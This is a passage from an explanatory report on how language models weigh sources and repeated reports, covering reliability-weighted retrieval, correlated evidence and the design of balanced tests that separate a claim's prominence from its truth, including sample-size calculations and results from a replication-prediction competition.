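|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Predicting who will leave a health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

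The gains are consistent but small, and on exam questions the best model alone did better than any combination, though a user may not know in advance which model is best. The learned weights raised accuracy from 17 to 25 per cent on exam questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, so most shared errors remained.

Estimating accuracy from agreement assumes that the models' errors are unrelated. If several models learned the same false claim from the same text, their agreement makes them all look more accurate. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains that comparing models' answers can reveal how biased each is relative to the others, but not a bias they all share. Outside sources can reinforce such errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model is more likely to adopt an outside error if it matches a wrong answer the model already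 treated as plausible.

### Retrieval that estimates reliability

Ordinary retrieval selects documents by how well they match the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also estimates how accurate each source is. A language model first answers a set of test questions using each source's documents separately. The system takes a vote on each question, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, and repeats the vote with these scores as weights. When a user asks a question, the system uses the most reliable sources that have relevant documents.

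In one example, two sources give November 2018 as the date a television series returned, and a third gives November 2017. A majority vote picks 2018. The system estimates that the first two sources are right 26 and 32 per cent of the time and the third 89 per cent, so it correctly answers 2017.

In tests with simulated sources of mixed quality, the system consistently beat both majority voting and ordinary retrieval. With 1,000 sources, consulting four per question cut the text the model processed by 99 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

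Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 18, 54 and 66 per cent, compared with actual figures of 17, 61 and 74. This test may have been fairly easy, because the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the search results could have included articles about the same fact-checks. The researchers expect the method to struggle on specialised topics, where few other sources are available.

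The system doesn't check for copying, so its weights could be misleading. In a simulation where four fifths of the sources were copiers, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava found that weighting sources by accuracy without detecting copies did worse than a simple vote. Because the copiers agreed with one another, the method rated them as accurate and gave them even more weight.

If the sources remain divided, a system can report the disagreement instead of choosing a side. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a design that measures how strongly the retrieved documents conflict. Depending on the result, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

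### What a second report from the same source is worth

The simplest remedy is to tell a language model to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) found that this instruction can make good models worse.

The researchers gave four models puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each made three reports. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt stated how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, so they could calculate the correct probability for every puzzle. Agreeing reports from one source count for less if their errors are correlated, as with the effective number of estimates. Three agreeing reports count as much as 1.7 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and 1.3 if it is 0.6.

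The instruction to the models was to use only the earliest report from each source. When errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 puzzles. Their answers had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but following it typically put them off by about 21 percentage points because it meant ignoring four of the six reports.

GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 puzzles, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when errors were unrelated and improved them when the reports were copies. So developers can't judge such an instruction by how well a model obeys it. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and keeping it only if the model's probabilities become more accurate.

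## How can a test separate prominence from reliability?

Suppose a researcher tests two language models on 100 claims, half of them true. Forty of the 50 true claims are famous, but only 10 of the 50 false ones are. The first model accepts every famous claim and rejects every obscure one. The second ignores fame, weighs the evidence, and gets 80 per cent of each kind of claim right.

| Kind of claim | Number in this test | Number in a balanced test | First model gets right | Second model gets right |
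|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and true | 40 | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Famous and false | 10 | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| Obscure and true | 10 | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| Obscure and false | 40 | 25 | 100% | 80% |

Both models score 80 per cent, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. With 25 claims of each kind, the second model still scores 80 per cent, but the first falls to 50 per cent, no better than random guessing.

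### Choosing an answer key

The researcher needs to know which claims are true without relying on their popularity. Expert opinion is a doubtful standard of truth, because experts may also be impressed by a famous journal. Rajtmajer and colleagues designed their automated systems for SCORE, the large replication programme, to predict how human experts would rate each claim. A system could predict those ratings well by copying any respect the experts have for prestige.

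Replications are a better answer key because they bring new data, but they are noisy. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the 13 methods SCORE used to decide whether a finding had replicated. At typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion.

Errors in the answer key make real differences between models harder to see. If the key is wrong for a random 15 per cent of claims, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time will score 64 per cent (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15), and a perfect model will score 85 per cent.

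Researchers could also build the answer key from accepted claims that strong new evidence overturned at a known time. They can then give the model documents from before or after that date. A model that has only articles from June 2025 shouldn't be marked wrong for missing the later retraction of Wang and Fan's paper. The key should include only reversals of the finding itself, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism.

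Measured quantities work well for numerical questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues took many of their quantities from World Bank statistics and a long-running American survey, including the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Few web pages are likely to discuss such a figure. But the subject of a question can also be prominent. The models were 93 per cent more accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about other countries. A balanced test should therefore include the same mix of countries in every cell.

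Invented facts are the easiest to control. Ahdritz and Kleiman generate their fictional documents with a program, so researchers can make a new set if the old one leaks into training text. However, invented facts can test only how a model uses the documents it receives. Testing whether repetition in training has led a model to accept a falsehood requires real claims that people have repeated on the web for years.

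### Filling the four cells

Famous false claims are hard to choose because many are known mainly as myths. A model's training data may contain more articles debunking the claim that people use ten per cent of their brains than articles endorsing it. The researcher should therefore count endorsements separately from mentions and record the date of the count.

The cells should also be alike in other respects, such as the age and field of their papers. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and papers in large fields have more potential citers. If the famous papers are mostly old medical studies and the obscure ones are mostly recent economics papers, a difference between the cells could come from age or field. Matching each famous paper with an obscure one from the same field and year removes much of this problem.

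### Hiding, showing and shuffling the signs of fame

A researcher can measure the effect of a citation count by showing a model the same finding several times and changing only the count. Suppose the model gives the finding a 70 per cent chance of being true when the page lists 1,200 citations, and 55 per cent when it lists 12. If the researcher has averaged out the model's random variation, the citation count caused the 15-point difference.

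A version with no count is also useful as a baseline. If real counts make the model more accurate than this baseline, they contain useful information. If shuffled counts make it less accurate, the model relies on counts even when they are misleading. Hiding the count is not enough to hide a paper's prominence, because the model may recognise a famous paper from its abstract.

The Münster Center for Open Science's *Guess the Replication* applies part of this idea to people. Players read a study's title and abstract and guess whether it replicated. For some studies, they also see the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. If the game chooses those studies at random, comparing guesses made with and without the impact factor will show how much it sways people.

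Details of presentation can affect a model's choices more than the source does. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the order of the reports changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points, while swapping the sources' records changed them by less than one. A test should therefore show each item with the reports in both orders. Adding irrelevant text also reduced this model's order effect, from 42 to 16 points. So if one version of a prompt has an extra paragraph about sources, the other version needs filler of the same length.

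### Copies and separate confirmations

A test of repetition has to specify where each report came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the content of reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. Suppose two reports agree, each source is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The shared answer is 80 per cent likely to be correct if one report copies the other, and 94 per cent likely if they are independent. A model that can't distinguish the two cases has to give the same probability in both, and even the midpoint, 87 per cent, is off by 7 points each time.

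A test should keep the number of speakers the same when it changes the evidence. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues always had two people deliver two messages, and varied only whether the messages came from one observation or two. Rewording a report does not make it a separate observation. Metales and colleagues point out that their differently worded reports show how models respond to variety, not whether models can recognise independent reporting.

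Many real reports are partly dependent, and a test can include these too. Shao and colleagues generated such cases with two random steps. First, a source learns the correct answer with a certain probability. Each report then repeats what the source learned, sometimes with errors.

For example, suppose the source is right 75 per cent of the time and each report garbles its answer 20 per cent of the time. A report is then right 65 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). If three reports from this source agree and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives their answer a probability of 74 per cent. The probability would be 65 per cent if the reports were exact copies of one another and 86 per cent if they were independent. The researcher can therefore measure how far a model's estimate is from the correct probability, as well as whether repetition changed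 it.

### What to report

Overall accuracy is not enough, even in a balanced test. Let FT be the percentage of famous true claims that a model accepts, FF the percentage of famous false ones, and OT and OF the same for obscure claims. Then:

effect of truth = ½ × [(FT − FF) + (OT − OF)]

effect of prominence = ½ × [(FT − OT) + (FF − OF)]

Suppose a model accepts 90 per cent of famous true claims, 60 per cent of famous false ones, 70 per cent of obscure true ones and 20 per cent of obscure false ones. On average, truth raises its acceptance rate by 40 points and prominence raises it by 30. Its accuracy is 70 per cent. Another model that accepted 70 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, regardless of fame, would be equally accurate, but prominence would have no effect on its acceptance rate.

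The four separate figures also matter because the average understates the harm. Fame raised the first model's acceptance of true claims by 20 points and its acceptance of false claims by 40.

If the model gives probabilities, the researcher should also check calibration, or whether claims given an 80 per cent chance turn out to be true about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a model gives every famous claim 80 per cent and every obscure claim 20 per cent. It would be perfectly calibrated on the 100 claims at the start of this section, but badly overconfident in the balanced test, where half the claims in each group are true. The researcher can't check calibration in a cell that contains only true claims, and so has to check it separately for famous and obscure claims. If the cells instead divide sources by fame and reliability, each has both true and false claims, and the researcher can check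 all four.

A single experiment may not show how a model generally behaves. In one part of the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by less than one point when reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one. In another setup, the same kind of change moved them by 42 points. Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. The researchers planned 48 main tests of their remedies. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, two or three would have seemed significant even if no remedy had worked, so they applied a stricter standard.

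### How many claims are enough?

Suppose a model accepts 50 per cent of obscure false claims and 60 per cent of famous false ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of claims needed in each cell is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a test needs about 390 claims in each cell, or 1,560 in all. Detecting a difference of five points would take about four times as many. If the researcher wants only the average effect of fame across true and false claims, about 195 per cell is enough.

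Showing the same claim with different citation counts is more efficient, because each claim serves as its own comparison. Suppose a high count makes the model switch from rejecting to accepting 15 per cent of all claims, and from accepting to rejecting 5 per cent. About 155 claims, each shown twice, would be enough to detect the 10-point difference.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones. If 390 questions come in groups of ten, with each group about one paper, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 205 independent questions.

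Published tests can be far smaller than this. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, criticised a study that used five test claims per field to rank ways of predicting replications. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least four of the five right 19 per cent of the time.

### Giving better sources better information

Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned claims to news outlets at random, so a model gained no accuracy by trusting better outlets. Another test is needed to measure how much such trust can improve accuracy.

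Suppose two sources disagree on a series of yes-or-no questions. One has a better record, and it is also the more famous source in half the questions.

| Rule | Score if the better source is right half the time | Score if the better source is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the better source | 50% | 80% |
| Follow the more famous source | 50% | 50% |

If each outlet is equally likely to report the truth, both rules score the same. When better sources are right more often, the score measures how much a model gains by recognising them and using that knowledge. To build this test, researchers could invent facts and use a weighted lottery to decide which outlet reports the true version, giving outlets with better records a better chance. A model couldn't know the facts in advance, so it could beat 50 per cent only by judging the sources.

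### What existing tests control

The table compares eight tests that appear in this report.

| Test | Answer key | Fame and reliability varied separately | Copies compared with separate evidence | Better sources right more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Measured quantities and trivia | Yes | No | No |
| Schuster and colleagues | None | No, only fame | Partly | No |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman | Invented facts | No | No | Yes |
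| Alemohammad and colleagues | None | No, signs of fame hidden | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Invented facts, for some questions | No, only reliability | Yes | No |
| Metales and colleagues | Invented and altered facts | No, only fame | Partly | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Exact probabilities | No | Yes | No, all equally reliable |
| *Predicting Replicability Challenge* | Replications | No | No | Not applicable |

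None of the eight tests has every control. Ashkinaze and colleagues come closest to the four-cell design, but they didn't test copies. In the test by Ahdritz and Kleiman, the trustworthy sources are also famous, so a model could do well by following famous names. Zhang and colleagues give no correct answer for 9,000 of the 24,000 questions they put to each model, because they wanted to see which evidence changed the model's choice.

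Several smaller tests that share the same sources may be more practical than one test that varies every factor, because each extra factor multiplies the number of cells. Two levels each of fame, reliability and copying make eight cells, which would require 3,120 claims at 390 per cell.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's competition for automated systems that predict whether research claims will replicate is a test whose answers don't depend on attention. Teams could train their systems on past replications, starting with 300 selected from a database of more than 3,000, according to the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. For each new claim, they received details of the article, the result to be replicated and, where available, its effect size and p-value.

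The organisers scored the systems by their average squared error, known as the Brier score. A constant answer of 50 per cent gets 0.25. In the first round, every team at least beat random probabilities, which score about 0.33 on average.

| Round | Teams | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
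| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 61% | 29% |

Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the median system rated the one that replicated higher 53 per cent of the time in the first round and 66 per cent in the second, when the teams had the first round's results to learn from.

The third round was less successful, and the Center for Open Science explains why by splitting the score into parts:

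Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty, the replication rate multiplied by the failure rate, was about 0.25 in all three rounds. Resolution measures how well a system separates claims that replicate from those that don't. In the third round, resolution fell slightly, but calibration may have worsened more. Among the claims that the systems rated most likely to replicate, far fewer replicated than predicted.

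The systems may have learned from the earlier rounds to expect a replication rate of more than 50 per cent. The subject had also changed from SCORE's social science to health behaviour. With only 41 claims, chance could also explain some of the decline. A team's top-rated fifth contains about eight claims, so one result can change its figure for that group by 12 points.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a target of consistently scoring below 0.20 for automated prediction to become a practical way to evaluate research, so beating 0.25 is a first step but not enough on its own.

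The competition also can't show whether the systems relied on fame. Teams could read the papers and see where they had appeared, so a system might have used the journal or the authors. Fame alone probably doesn't explain the second round's results, since citation counts have been poor predictors of replication in social science. The organisers could test for reliance on fame by rerunning each system with the journal and authors removed or swapped.

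Researchers could also compare results for famous and obscure papers. But even if the 303 claims from all three rounds were split evenly among the four groups, each group would have only about 76, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points but not one of 10.

### Isn't fame sometimes good evidence?

In the 100 claims at the start of this section, learning that a claim is famous should multiply the odds that it is true by four. A balanced test removes this link between fame and truth, then marks the model down for relying on fame, so it may penalise a habit that works well elsewhere.

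This is a reason to use the balanced test for diagnosis and to test the model on a natural sample as well. The natural sample shows how often the model is right in ordinary use, while the balanced one shows how it reaches its answers. Researchers can also compare how much fame shifts the model's odds with how much the evidence justifies. If fame multiplies the odds by ten when a factor of four would be correct, the model relies on fame too much, even in the natural sample.

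A stricter test gives the model better evidence alongside the sign of fame. If the prompt describes a large, careful replication, the original paper's citation count should hardly affect the answer. The prompt can also state that half of the famous claims in the set are false. If the model still favours famous claims, the fact that fame usually helps in judging truth doesn't justify that preference.

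### Famous papers get checked more

Suppose there are 1,000 famous papers and 1,000 obscure ones, and 100 in each group are seriously wrong. Critics catch 60 of the wrong famous papers but only 15 of the wrong obscure ones, and journals retract them. Anyone who used retractions as the answer key would conclude that famous papers are four times as likely to be wrong, even though the two groups were equally reliable to begin with.

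Among the papers that remain, the pattern is reversed. About 4.3 per cent of the famous ones are wrong (40 of 940), compared with 8.6 per cent of the obscure ones (85 of 985). Fame has become a sign of reliability because of the checking. To measure how the two groups differ in reliability, researchers have to check papers from both equally thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

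Replications avoid part of this problem, but replicated studies aren't a random sample either. The 21 findings from *Nature* and *Science* mentioned earlier were all high-profile, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The replication guessing game leaves out studies with mixed results, which make up about a third of its database. Leaving them out makes the answers clearer but removes cases where a careful judge should be unsure.

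Having too many famous papers overall doesn't bias a balanced test, because it compares the cells separately, but unrepresentative papers within a cell can still bias it. If researchers replicate famous studies because they matter and obscure ones because they are cheap to repeat, the two groups will differ in more than fame. The best remedy is to draw papers at random within each cell before anyone knows the replication results, and to report how many replications were never completed.

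### Has the model already seen the answers?

A model may have memorised how a replication turned out, and this is more likely if the study is famous. Suppose a model has memorised the outcomes for 40 per cent of famous studies and 5 per cent of obscure ones, and its guesses on the rest are right half the time. It will score 70 per cent on the famous studies and 52.5 per cent on the obscure ones. A researcher could mistake the effect of memorisation for better judgement about famous studies.

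The first round of the challenge avoided the problem by using replications whose results were still unpublished. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, goes further by using forthcoming randomised trials. Competitors forecast the results from each trial's plan, and the pilot has $500,000 in prizes.

Testing a model on new results rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have learned a distorted view of the subject. The Agency Fund points out that models trained on published research inherit its publication bias. A model might therefore predict that a new teaching tool will work because journals have mostly published favourable studies of similar tools. The test should measure this error, and an unpublished trial gives researchers a fair way to detect it.
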